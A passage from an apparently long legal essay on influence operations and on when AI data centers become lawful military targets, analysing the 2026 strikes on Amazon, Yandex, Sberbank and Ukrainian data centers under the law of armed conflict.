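Shutting down a pipeline can also silence people who aren't part of the deception. The Latin American researchers at the Social Research Center seem to have done their work in good faith, and a reader in Bogotá might have found it useful. The problem is greater when a foreign campaign repeats views that many citizens sincerely hold. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. Many Americans have strong opinions about AI without any foreign influence, and a government that can suppress "foreign" arguments about it will be tempted to label its domestic critics foreign.

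This objection is strong when applied to suppressing opinions but weak when applied to removing false identities, because nobody has a right to pose as a Peruvian education office. If a platform labels a state-run outlet or closes an account with an invented owner, readers can still find the argument and judge it with better information. The objection is also a reason to prefer court action to military operations, since the owner of a seized domain can challenge the seizure, while people cut off by a secret cyber operation may never learn who did it.

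The reciprocity objection is that a government which claims a right to disrupt foreign propaganda systems must expect others to claim the same right against its own. *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025) reported on a US Special Operations Command document that asked for AI agents to "increase the scale of influence operations" abroad. The document said such a program could control narratives and influence audiences in real time, and one stated aim was to "suppress dissenting arguments". The command replied that humans oversee its AI systems and that its operations comply with American law and don't target the American public, but this would not reassure people in the targeted countries.

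The document lists technology the command hoped to buy within five to seven years, so it isn't evidence that such a system was running. But the United States has run covert propaganda with older tools. Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had used fake accounts during the pandemic to turn Filipinos against China's Covid vaccine. New Zealand's example would cover that campaign if its effects were serious enough.

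A legal rule can't exempt a free country's propaganda on the grounds that its cause is better, as American officials might argue. The claim may be true of a particular message, but Moscow and Tehran would say the same about theirs. A rule against inciting violence or lying about how to vote would be easier to defend, because most governments could follow it without giving up anything they need. A rule against all covert influence could make the Special Operations Command's own contractors legitimate targets.

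### Serbian state television

Even in wartime, a state may attack only military objectives. The best-known test of whether propaganda can make a broadcaster a military objective is NATO's strike on the headquarters of Serbian state television, RTS, in Belgrade on April 23, 1999. The missiles killed 16 people when they hit in the early hours while staff were at work.

One reason NATO gave for the attack was that the broadcasting system was part of the Yugoslav army's command and communications network. NATO officials also complained about the station's propaganda, and earlier that month a spokesman had suggested that the station could avoid attack by giving equal time to Western news.

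A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal reviewed the strike in its final report of June 2000. It thought the attack was legally acceptable insofar as NATO aimed to disrupt military communications. It was much more doubtful about targeting propaganda, writing that stopping government broadcasts might weaken morale but that this alone might not satisfy the test for a military objective. Elsewhere it said more firmly that media can be a legitimate target if they incite crimes, as in Rwanda, but not if they merely build support for the war.

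The committee accepted that NATO's main aim was to disrupt communications, found that the deaths were not clearly disproportionate, and recommended no investigation. Amnesty International called the strike a war crime. The committee's conclusion about NATO deserves some caution because the committee relied heavily on NATO's public statements and no court ever ruled on the question. Its reasoning about propaganda is more persuasive. If raising morale alone made something a lawful target, an enemy could bomb newspapers, churches and pop concerts. The strike also did little to silence the station, which was back on the air within hours.

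The same reasoning applies to a model that writes patriotic posts. It would not apply to a model that an army used to imitate an enemy general's voice and order troops to retreat, because that model would contribute directly to the fighting. In March 2022 hackers put a fake video on a Ukrainian news site in which Ukraine's president appeared to tell soldiers to surrender. The fake was clumsy and fooled few people, but a good one could affect a battle. If the aim is only to interrupt a broadcast or a stream of posts, jamming or a remote shutdown endangers far fewer people than a missile does. Some governments wouldn't regard jamming or a remote shutdown as an "attack".

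### Did the Yandex strikes silence Russian bots?

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centers belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. On October 12, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy told the Warsaw Security Forum that it had since become "a little easier to breathe" on social media because there were fewer bots. Others said that accounts supporting Germany's far-right AfD, Britain's Reform party and Donald Trump had suddenly gone quiet.

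The main evidence came from the internet company Cloudflare. Allnutt's *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence* (2026) reports that automated traffic from Yandex's network had fallen to roughly 0.4% of its recent peak. According to InternetUA's *«Стало легше дихати в соцмережах»* (2026), Euronews found that Sunday's traffic was about 94% below the late-September average. The InternetUA headline wrongly presents this as a fall in the number of bots.

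The traffic data is real, but it measures web crawling rather than social media activity. Yandex's search engine sends out programs called crawlers to visit websites and index them, and Cloudflare counts these as bots. When the data centers went down, the crawling mostly stopped. A researcher who tracks Russian propaganda networks told Allnutt that social media accounts for a negligible share of the requests in the chart.

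Other charts were presented as counts of political posts, but they were worse evidence. Heer (2026) notes in *The Probably Fake Russian Troll Exodus* that nobody knew the source of one that appeared to show a collapse in posts promoting the AfD. Some graphs covered a day that had not finished, according to i24NEWS's *Ukraine hits Yandex data centers; Zelensky claims fewer bots, hate speech online* (2026). Comparing a partial day with full days makes the number of posts appear to fall sharply.

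Researchers who track known influence accounts found no such collapse. Crosscheck's *London Economic* (2026) reported that none of the research teams tracking them had seen a significant decline. Lrytas' *NKVC* (2026) reports that Lithuania's National Crisis Management Centre found no significant change in Russian information pressure on the country after the strikes. Two days before that finding appeared, Lithuania's prime minister, Mindaugas Sinkevičius, suggested more strikes on Russian data centers when asked about protecting European elections, according to Meduza's *Lithuanian prime minister says more Ukrainian strikes on Russian data centers* (2026).

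A small effect is still possible. Holnburger (2026), in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, thinks that the viral charts are misleading but that the strikes could still affect Russian operations. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, points out that researchers have less access to social media data than they used to, which makes any such effect harder to detect. All of these checks date from within a week of the strikes. Even so, there was no good evidence for Zelenskyy's claim.

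Zelenskyy said the strikes were retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers, and he presented the supposed fall in bot activity as a welcome result. Silencing bots would have been a poor legal ground for the strikes. Posts that help the AfD might eventually reduce German aid to Ukraine, but that contributes only very indirectly to Russia's military action, and protecting a Lithuanian election isn't a military advantage for Ukraine. The strikes would probably also have been a poor way to silence bots, because the Russian operators whom OpenAI exposed that same week had been using an American chatbot and staff in Latin America, neither of which depended on Yandex's servers.

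## When AI infrastructure is a lawful target in war

Russia and Ukraine were already at war when Ukrainian drones hit Yandex, so the legality of those strikes depends mainly on what each building contributed to Russia's armed forces. The law of armed conflict allows attacks only on military objectives, which Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I defines with a two-part test. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either part is civilian, and neither side may target it.

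This definition binds all states as customary law, and it leaves no category between military objectives and civilian objects. A data center that serves both an army and a bank, often called a "dual-use object", is a military objective if it meets the definition, however many civilians depend on it. Michael Schmitt, in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, gives the example of a power plant that supplies a military command post while nearly all of its electricity goes to civilians.

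### Nature, location, use and purpose

An object contributes to military action by its nature if it is inherently military, like a warplane. A commercial data center isn't, however powerful its chips are. An object can also contribute by its location, like a bridge on the enemy's supply route, but *Dual-Purpose Objects* (Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, Lieber Institute, 2026) says location will rarely matter for a data center unless it is on a military base. Most data centers can therefore become targets only through their present use or their "purpose", which means their intended future use.

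The test of present use is fairly easy to apply. Just Security's analysts think a data center contributes effectively to military action if it stores military intelligence, supports the planning of operations or runs military AI, but not if it only holds personnel files on park rangers.

Purpose is harder to judge because the attacker has to predict what the enemy will do. Schmitt would require evidence good enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will put the object to military use. Alcala and Nasu seem to accept less. They suggest that privately owned computers with exceptional processing power could qualify as targets because they are an alternative source of computing for battlefield simulations, even if no army is using them. As an example of such simulations, they cite those that the American nuclear weapons program runs on El Capitan, a government supercomputer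 in California.

That example shows that armed forces want very fast computers, but not that they intend to take over a particular private one. Almost any large AI cluster could run a battlefield simulation, so if capability were enough to make a cluster a lawful target, most of the industry would be open to attack as soon as a war began. Schmitt's reading is better, and Alcala and Nasu themselves warn against presuming that data centers are targetable.

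Evidence of purpose can also get stronger as a war goes on. US Navy guidance says that civilian runways may become military objectives once the enemy's military runways are out of action. Casey Biggerstaff, another West Point lawyer, applies this reasoning to Russian refineries in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* (2026). If an army had lost its own computing sites and only a few commercial ones could replace them, an attacker could reasonably expect the army to use those.

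### Contracts and past training

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a contract to provide cloud computing to the American military, but that doesn't make every building they own a military objective. Just Security's analysts say the particular object must itself serve the military or be certain to do so, whatever contracts its owner has. Alcala and Nasu, however, think a contract for the military use of equipment can be sufficient evidence of its intended use.

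These positions are compatible if the contract is specific enough. An agreement to reserve a hall in a named building for an army's targeting system from next month is good evidence that the building will be put to military use, but one that lets the army buy computing from a company with a hundred buildings is very weak evidence about any one of them. The broader agreement may even be evidence against military use of a foreign site, since the United States generally requires its contractors to keep military data on American soil or on its own military premises.

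A cluster also doesn't become a lawful target just because it once trained a military model. An army using the model already has a copy, and destroying the cluster won't remove it. But if the cluster still retrains the model every week on new battlefield data, it is in current military use and can be a lawful target. When that work ends for good, the cluster becomes a civilian object again.

### Definite advantage and backup copies

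A definite advantage is concrete and perceptible, though it need not be immediate. It must also be military, so economic damage and lower morale don't count. A claims commission for the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia suggested that few military advantages are more evident than effective pressure to end a conflict. Schmitt objects that this removes the word "military" from the test, and he is right, because bombing almost anything that civilians value might put pressure on their government.

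Armies keep copies of their files, which makes it harder to judge whether destroying one gives the attacker a military advantage. Just Security's analysts think the attacker still gains a little when an identical copy is available elsewhere, but Alcala and Nasu think duplication can reduce the advantage so far that the object is no longer a military objective. UNIDIR, by contrast, holds that the assessment must ignore backups.

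Under UNIDIR's position, an army cannot protect its whole network simply by duplicating it. But it is hard to call an advantage "perceptible" if the enemy loses nothing, and what the enemy loses depends on the target. Destroying one of five copies of an archive of satellite pictures achieves almost nothing by itself, so an attacker that can destroy all five in one campaign has a better argument than one that can reach only a single copy. Destroying the chips that run a model deprives the army of computing power unless it has spare chips ready, even if the model's weights are safe elsewhere.

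### Can a company or its revenue be a target?

From July 2026, Ukraine struck more than 20 warehouses belonging to Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer. President Zelenskyy said that the first warehouses hit handled drone components, but he also described the strikes as "long-range sanctions". In the Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (2026), Davit Khachatryan criticizes that phrase because a government can sanction a company but can lawfully attack only objects. Wildberries has roughly 200 major facilities, and evidence that one warehouse supplies the army doesn't make the others lawful targets.

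The best argument for assessing a cloud company's data centers together is that they can operate as a unit. Khachatryan accepts that an attacker may sometimes assess the parts of an air defense network together, because they perform a military function together. A cloud company resembles such a network more than a chain of warehouses does, since it can move an army's work from one data center to another within minutes. But most of its sites may never receive any of that work, so the attacker would need evidence about which sites share it. An attack on any one of those sites is also likely to achieve less if the work can move to many others.

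An older dispute is whether a state may attack its enemy's sources of revenue. The United States says that military objectives include objects that contribute to an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, and the standard example is oil for export, which pays for weapons. Most states and commentators reject this because nearly every productive business helps pay for a war. A government that loses revenue may also borrow, raise taxes or cut its health budget before it cuts military spending.

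Biggerstaff defends a careful version of the American view that doesn't treat all revenue as military. A former Pentagon general counsel has said that each additional link between an object and its military contribution generally makes the advantage of attacking it less certain. But Biggerstaff thinks an attacker can sometimes trace revenue to military spending, and cites a Ukrainian official's claim that oil extraction and refining fund around 90% of Russia's defense budget. The argument is reasonable for a state with one dominant source of income, though the attacker must still guess how the enemy's finance ministry will react.

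The revenue a data center earns is a weak reason for attacking it. An AI company's earnings go first to its suppliers and investors. Only part reaches the treasury, which spends most of it on things other than the war. Even a lawyer who accepted the American view that objects sustaining a war effort can be targeted would struggle to show that the attack offered a definite military advantage. The case is stronger if the data center runs design software for a missile factory, because its use then contributes to military action regardless of what it earns.

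### Civilian servers in a shared building

Even if a data center is a military objective, the attacker must still weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. Governments and lawyers disagree about whether that harm includes damage to civilian parts of the target itself. The United States and Israel hold that a building that can't be attacked in part is a military objective as a whole, so damage to a bank's servers inside it doesn't count. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker should count damage to those servers as civilian harm and take feasible precautions to spare them. Just Security's analysts describe this view as widely accepted too.

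The American and Israeli view is simpler to apply, since an attacker can rarely find out which tenant uses which server. It also follows from the rule that an object is either military or civilian. But under this view, an attacker must count damage to a bank's servers if they are in the building next to the army's, but not if they are in the army's building, although the bank and its customers lose just as much either way. The ICRC's view seems preferable because it avoids this inconsistency and requires the attacker to count only the damage it can reasonably foresee.

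The disagreement concerns only property inside the target. Both sides would count harm to a technician working there, as well as foreseeable deaths and injuries elsewhere, for example if a hospital lost a system it needed to treat patients. Mere inconvenience doesn't count, and it is unsettled whether a loss of service without physical consequences ever does. After the Yandex strikes, outages affected taxi apps and glucose monitors, according to DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026). A missed taxi is an inconvenience, but a diabetic who can't check their blood sugar may end up in the hospital.

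If a campus has several buildings and only one serves the army, the others remain civilian objects, and damage to them counts in the proportionality assessment on either view.

### Is data an object?

Everyone agrees that a server is an object, but the treaties don't settle whether the files on it are objects too. If they are, an attacker may not deliberately delete civilian files, and must count their loss as civilian damage when attacking something else. The Lieber Institute's *Accountability for Cyber War Crimes* (2024) points out that the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court doesn't define "object", and that Additional Protocol I defines civilian objects only as those that aren't military objectives.

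Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought that data is not an object, because the word ordinarily means something visible and tangible. Israel agrees, but France and Norway are among the states that extend protection to civilian data. The ICRC argues that replacing paper files with digital ones should not reduce the legal protection of their contents.

The textual argument is reasonable, since the drafters in 1977 were probably thinking of physical things, but the ICRC's argument better fits the law's purpose. Burning a paper archive of land titles would plainly damage a civilian object, and deleting the only copy of a digital archive would harm the same people in the same way. For AI, the issue matters most for training data and model weights. If data isn't an object, a belligerent could erase a civilian hospital network's diagnostic model and claim that it had destroyed no civilian object.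 It would still have to respect the special protection of medical services, but a school's tutoring model has no equivalent protection.

### When a cyber operation counts as an attack

The rules on distinction and proportionality apply mainly to "attacks", and governments disagree about whether a cyber operation counts as an attack if it only stops a system from working.

Under an internal guide from Ukraine's defense ministry, a cyber operation is an attack if it injures or kills someone, damages or destroys physical objects, or causes a loss of function so serious that the owner has to replace physical components. Inna Zavorotko, a colonel who heads the ministry's international law division, describes the guide in the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Operations in the Multidomain Battlespace* (2026) and applies it to the December 2023 operation against Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator.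 That operation cut off about 24 million subscribers for two days and also disabled bank terminals and relays for air-raid alerts. Zavorotko thinks it can plausibly count as an attack, but the evidence offered is lost service and lost money rather than components that needed replacing, so this reasoning implies a lower threshold than the ministry's own.

In August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence said its cyber specialists had disrupted Wildberries' payments and customer service. France's published position on what counts as an attack covers systems that stop providing their service, even temporarily and reversibly. Khachatryan therefore goes too far in saying that a disruption that ended within days and left the systems intact was not an attack under any interpretation.

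If a civilian laboratory's cluster is not a military objective, a belligerent may not bomb it. On the narrow view of "attack", however, the belligerent might lawfully interrupt the laboratory's training for a week by remote means. It would still owe civilians the looser duty of "constant care", which the Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of Care* proposes as a source of wartime data protection. Some lawyers would also rely on Article 48, which requires the parties to direct their "operations", not just their attacks, only against military objectives.

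### Doubt and precautions

An attacker rarely knows for certain what a data center is doing. The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt must treat the site as civilian. Until 2023, the American military's manual denied that customary law contained such a presumption. It now requires commanders to presume that objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

Commanders can't eliminate all doubt about whether a target is lawful. How much doubt is tolerable depends on how valuable the target would be, how likely the attack is to succeed, and how many civilians would suffer if the intelligence were wrong. The attacker must make this judgment before the attack. Iranian state television said that Iran had struck Amazon's data centers to identify their role in supporting the enemy. Just Security's analysts reply that nobody may attack a building to find out whether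 it is a lawful target.

The attacker must also take all feasible precautions. These include checking what the site does, looking for another target that would give a similar advantage, and choosing the weapon and time that endanger the fewest civilians. If a remote operation would work about as well as a missile and could cut off the army's access while leaving other customers connected, the attacker should use it. The attacker must give an effective warning of any attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances don't permit one. An attacker will often have a good reason not to give a warning, because the time it gives staff to leave could also let the army move its work.

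A state that attacks the power supply instead faces further limits. The protocol specially protects nuclear power stations if an attack could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses, and that protection ends only in very narrow circumstances. Countries that haven't joined the protocol must still take particular care with these plants.

### The defender's duty to separate

An army that puts its targeting software on a hospital's cloud server makes the hospital's data easier to attack lawfully. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) warns that putting military data and models on shared commercial clouds makes civilian infrastructure a more plausible target and the harm harder to contain. The law therefore requires governments, too, to take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control.

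The safest option is for military and civilian systems not to share data centers. South Korea built a separate defense data center, and when North Korea attacked it, civilian services were unaffected. If a government needs a commercial provider, it can ask for separate facilities, such as the self-contained modular data centers that Amazon makes for the Pentagon. If that isn't possible, it can at least keep military work away from buildings that host health or banking systems.

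Governments can object that separating military and civilian systems isn't always feasible. Israel says that commercial clouds give it computing power and storage that state-owned data centers alone can't. That may be true, but it is a better reason for sharing a company's technology than for sharing a building with a hospital. No one can separate the systems quickly once fighting starts. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) points out that decisions made in peacetime may determine the risk to civilians.

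Even if the defender neglects this duty, the attacker must still observe proportionality and take precautions. Otherwise the bank's customers would lose their protection because of an arrangement they probably knew nothing about.

### Reprisals and neutral territory

Kyiv's description of the Yandex strikes as retaliation doesn't affect whether they were lawful. Ukraine didn't need that justification if the sites were military objectives, and it couldn't rely on it if they were civilian, because Russia and Ukraine have both joined Additional Protocol I, which forbids reprisals against civilian objects. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act meant to force an enemy to stop violating the law of war.

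The United States disputes that customary law contains the same ban. Even if it is right, a state must demand that the enemy stop, exhaust other means and give a warning before taking reprisals. The response must be proportionate, and a very senior authority must approve it. Only the victim of the violation may take reprisals, and only against the state responsible, so Iran could not answer an American violation by hitting a civilian data center in Kuwait.

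Data centers in neutral countries are likely to cause more legal problems as armies rent computing abroad. DIESL notes that Ukraine moved critical government and banking systems to other countries in 2022. A 1907 Hague convention bars belligerents from fighting on neutral territory and forbids the neutral state to let them use it for various military purposes. But the neutral state need not stop them from using its telegraph and telephone lines, as long as it treats both sides alike.

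In 1999 the Pentagon's lawyers suggested that the exception in neutrality law covers systems that relay communications, not ones that generate information. A rented AI model that picks out bombing targets from drone footage generates information, so on that view a neutral government should stop a belligerent from using it. If the government refuses or can't, many lawyers would allow the other belligerent to act, but it would also need a justification under the UN Charter for using force on neutral territory. It would probably also start a second war. Asking the provider to act is much safer. Microsoft cut off the Israeli intelligence unit that had reportedly stored intercepted calls on the company's servers in the Netherlands.

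### Three cases

In each of these cases, two states are already at war and one is considering an air strike on a site in the other's territory.

An army could use a tenth of the servers in a commercial data center to run software that recommends artillery targets, while a bank's payment system runs on most of the rest. The building would be a military objective because of its present use, even though the army's share is small. Attacking it would also offer a definite advantage if that interrupted the targeting for even a few days during a battle. On the American and Israeli view, the attacker may then ignore damage to the bank's servers. On the ICRC's view, the attacker must count that damage, though ruined hardware alone would probably not outweigh the advantage of disabling the targeting system. Foreseeable civilian deaths might outweigh it on either view.

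If the army can switch to a second site within minutes, the attack would bring only a slight military advantage, and the attacker would have difficulty justifying the deaths of a dozen night-shift technicians. The attacker should also consider whether it could disconnect the army's servers remotely.

The second site is a civilian laboratory's training cluster. The laboratory is building a general-purpose model, has no military customers, and once trained a navigation system that the army still uses. None of this makes the cluster a military objective. The navigation system's training is over, and Schmitt's reading of "purpose" excludes speculation that the new model might be useful to the army. Alcala and Nasu's reading would give the attacker a stronger argument, but the attacker would still need to show a definite advantage from destroying a cluster that the army isn't using.

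Now suppose the attacker intercepts an order for the laboratory to start using the same cluster next week to adapt its model for the army's drones. The order is evidence of intended military use, so the cluster probably becomes a military objective before the work begins. The researchers are still civilians, and the attacker has to count harm to them as civilian harm. If the order instead requires the laboratory to hand over the finished model for the army to run elsewhere, the attacker would have to show that destroying the cluster would still keep the model from the army.

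The last site is a half-built data center with walls and cooling equipment but no chips. It has no present use, so its status depends on its purpose. If a cloud company is building it for ordinary customers, it is a civilian object, even if the company also sells services to the army from other sites. If the defense ministry has reserved the whole building for intelligence analysis, its purpose is clear enough to count as military.

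The attacker would still need a definite advantage. That is plausible if the building will open in two months and both sides expect the war to last for years. If the building won't open for two years, the fighting may be over by then, or the ministry may have found other computing. The missing chips also reduce the advantage, because the army could install them somewhere else. A strike at night, when the construction workers had gone home, might harm no civilians, but that would not make it lawful to bomb the cloud company's building.

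## The data center strikes of 2026 in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia

In March 2026, Iran struck Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, and American or Israeli forces apparently struck at least one data center in Tehran. Russia and Ukraine struck each other's data centers that autumn. Hardly anyone outside the governments and companies involved knows what any army kept on the servers that these drones and missiles hit. There is fairly good public evidence of what civilians lost but very little of what any army lost, so most legal verdicts on the strikes depend on assumptions about how armies used the servers.

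### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

On March 1, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian Shahed 136 drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. The strikes caused fires and power cuts, and the firefighting did further damage. A third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, apparently by a drone that hit something nearby. Just Security's analysts could not tell whether Iran had aimed at that building and missed or had been attacking something else. If Iran was attacking another, lawful target, it would have to show that it had taken feasible precautions and that the expected civilian harm was not excessive, but not that the data center served an army.

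The Intercept (2026) calls these the first deliberate attacks on private data centers in military history. Microsoft reported in 2022 that a Russian missile had hit a Ukrainian government data center early that year, so the 2026 strikes were new because they attacked a commercial provider. Another drone hit an Amazon site in Bahrain on April 1, according to a Financial Times report cited in an article published by Georgia Tech. Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai on April 2.

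Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guard had attacked Amazon's data centers "to identify" their role in enemy military and intelligence work. On March 31 state media announced that Iran would target American companies, including Microsoft, Google, Intel, HP and Palantir. Naming a company does not show that any particular building serves an army, and HP is better known for computers and printers than for running data centers.

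An army could plausibly have been using Amazon's sites. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) argues that armies rely on commercial clouds because their sensors produce more data than their own servers can process. American forces in Iran reportedly used AI-assisted systems to help find and rank about 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to ICT4Peace. Just Security's analysts write that the American military reportedly kept using Anthropic's Claude Code during the war, and presume it ran in Amazon's data centers. But Amazon has data centers around the world, and none of this shows that the American military was using the three that were damaged.

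The analysts found no public report that any army was using the three data centers. Under American rules, storing military data at a commercial site in the Gulf would have needed special permission, but AI that supports a fast-moving operation works better on computers close to the fighting. The analysts therefore think any military use of the sites was more likely to involve running AI than storing files. Use by Emirati or Bahraini forces, not only American ones, could have made a site a lawful target, because Iran's bombardment had put Iran in an armed conflict with both countries.

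The civilian losses are better documented. People in the UAE could not use some banking and food-delivery apps, and Amazon's data centers there were still disrupted on March 11. SMEX, a Beirut digital rights group, later reported that Amazon expected full restoration to take months. In September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored at two of its damaged facilities and nowhere else. In a proportionality assessment, the outages might amount to mere inconvenience, and the lost data would count only if data is legally an object, which is disputed.

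Just Security's analysts conclude that Iran violated the ban on attacking civilian objects if no army was using the data centers or was almost certain to use them. If an army was using them, they were lawful targets, but the analysts still would not call the attacks lawful because outsiders lack the information to judge proportionality and precautions. ICT4Peace also thinks the public record does not establish that the strikes were lawful.

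The gaps in the evidence count against Iran, because an attacker in doubt must treat a site as civilian. The explanation given on state television is a poor one. Taken literally, it suggests that Iran was in doubt, since a government that already knew what the data centers did would not have needed to identify their role. But the broadcaster may have garbled the commanders' reasons, and Iran may have had intelligence that it did not want to reveal.

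### The strikes in Tehran

On March 11 a missile hit a data center in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. The Georgia Tech article, relying on The Jerusalem Post, says American or Israeli forces apparently fired it. SMEX cites civil society reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centers in the city, one reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guard. These accounts don't establish which country carried out each strike or what it believed the data centers were used for.

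Bank Sepah has old ties to the armed forces. It absorbed several military-owned banks, and in 2007 the United States sanctioned it for serving companies involved in Iran's missile program. These ties make military use of its data center more likely than at an ordinary bank, but the attacker would still have to show what the building contributed to military action. If its systems arranged payments for missile parts, the attacker would have a fairly strong case. The case would be much weaker if the building only handled soldiers' wages and civilians' savings, because most states reject the American view that whatever pays for a war can be a target.

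A link to the Revolutionary Guard is also not enough to make a data center a military objective. The Guard is part of Iran's armed forces, and a data center that ran its drones or stored its intelligence would be a strong example of a military objective. But the Guard has large business interests, and a data center could be "linked" to it merely because a company it controls owns the building.

Much less is known about the civilian effects of the strikes in Tehran than about those in the Gulf. A strike on a large bank's computers could stop people from withdrawing money or receiving their pay, depending on what the site ran and whether the bank had a backup. There is also little legal analysis of the Tehran strikes. Just Security's article, published at about the same time as the Bank Sepah strike, covers only Iran's attacks. The same legal test applies to both sides, and the public evidence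 is not enough to conclude that the strikes in Tehran passed it.

### Russia's campaign against Ukrainian data centers

Russia began hitting Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications sites more often in mid-September. Attacks on September 23 cut off internet access for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv, according to Ukraine's digital ministry (Nelon, 2026, *Russian Strikes Hit Ukrainian Data Centers, Disrupting Internet for About 100,000 Households*). On September 25 Russian forces hit a Kyiv office building that housed a Datagroup data center. The next day they hit another office building with a data center run by Cosmonova, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). By October 8 Russian strikes had wrecked or damaged data centers belonging to at least eight companies.

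Russia's Defense Ministry called the strikes a "forced digital detox", according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a 'forced digital detox'* (2026). Russia also said Ukrainian military intelligence had used one of the sites, as Morales reports in *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* (2026). On October 11 the ministry said it had hit data centers, port facilities and ships serving the Ukrainian military's interests, according to Sputnik's *Russian Forces Hit Data Centers Used by Ukraine's Military* (2026). Sputnik is Russian state media, so its report is good evidence of what the ministry said but not of whether the claim was true.

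If military intelligence was using a data center, that site was probably a lawful target. But evidence about one site doesn't establish that the other companies' sites were lawful targets. A general statement that the targets served Ukraine's military "interests" is little help, because it could describe anything from a drone unit's servers to a phone company whose customers include soldiers.

President Zelenskyy replied that Russia was simply targeting ordinary life. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, also saw a broader aim than destroying military computers. It thought the Kremlin was looking for "alternative defeat mechanisms" after setbacks on the battlefield and wanted to weaken Ukraine's economy, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). This is an outside reading of Russian motives, but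 the "digital detox" remark fits it fairly well because it describes a loss to the public. Neither economic damage nor public discomfort is a military advantage.

The effects varied widely by site. Datagroup said all its services kept running from backup sites, but Cosmonova had to shut down its data center, which interrupted several television channels. If Ukraine's army was a Datagroup customer, its work may have continued smoothly too, which would leave Russia with only a small military advantage to weigh against the civilian harm.

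That harm may have included deaths. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reports that the September 25 attack on Kyiv's Solomianskyi district killed at least three people and injured seven, including a child. It isn't clear how many of them were in or near the data center. Such deaths are much easier to foresee when a data center is in a city office building than when it is on an isolated industrial site. Losing internet access can also endanger people in a city under bombardment, for example if a family misses an air-raid warning.

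On the public evidence, then, Russia has the beginnings of a legal case for one site and little more than assertion for the rest.

### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex and Sberbank

Ukrainian drones hit four large Russian data centers within a week:

- **October 8, Sasovo.** A fire shut down a Yandex data center southeast of Moscow completely. Nobody was hurt.
- **October 9, Kaluga.** Several modules of a second Yandex site were disabled. The Ukrainian drone maker Fire Point said its drones had done this and that the site was Yandex's largest, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026).
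- **October 11, Vladimir.** A third Yandex site, east of Moscow, went completely offline.
- **October 14.** Drones hit what Reuters called Russia's top data center, as CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) reports. The site was Sberbank's. Sberbank is a state-controlled bank that also develops AI models.

No further major strikes on Russian data centers seem to have occurred in the following weeks. On November 11, The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) still discussed only the October strikes.

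Zelenskyy said Ukraine was answering Russia. "We hit back. I can't give you all the details," he told journalists after the first strike. Another remark, that Ukraine always responds "in mirror-like fashion", did not explicitly claim responsibility, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. A former Ukrainian official wrote more bluntly that two could play at that game.

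Ukraine had given a more useful explanation for its strikes on Wildberries in July, when Zelenskyy said that the warehouses supplied drone components. Michael Schmitt, writing for Just Security, concluded that the warehouses were lawful targets if this was true. Zelenskyy's claim might have been false, but it described how the warehouses were used, which "We hit back" does not do for Yandex's buildings.

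The first strike may have been aimed at the Sasta machine-tool factory, which houses the Sasovo data center. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026) reports that the drones hit the factory. If Sasta was making tools for weapons plants, Ukraine could argue that the factory was the military objective and that the damage to Yandex was incidental. But Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* calls it a former factory, and Zelenskyy's remarks that day were about data centers. The later strikes on Kaluga and Vladimir also make it more likely that Ukraine was targeting the computers.

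Those computers may have been doing military work. Yandex is one of Russia's largest cloud companies and the state controls Sberbank, so either could have had customers in the armed forces or the arms industry. The public evidence doesn't show that these four sites did such work. Indirect evidence suggests that the Russian state relies on Yandex less than the company's size implies. DIESL, a digital economy research group, found that only about 5% of Russian public-sector internet domains appear to depend directly on it. This is weak evidence about the army, though, because a military intelligence system's cloud provider is unlikely to appear in public internet records.

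### What Russian civilians and companies lost

Yandex's network connectivity fell to about 70% of normal on the first day, according to data from the monitoring group NetBlocks in Antoniuk (2026), *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*. Users had trouble with Yandex's mail and file storage, and then with Russian Railways, T-Bank, the phone company MegaFon and the classified-ads site Avito. Meduza suggests some of these failures may have spread because Yandex was trying to move work from Sasovo to its other data centers. By the third strike, outages had affected more than 80 services, according to YAC News' *Drone strikes hit three Yandex data centres in four days* (2026).

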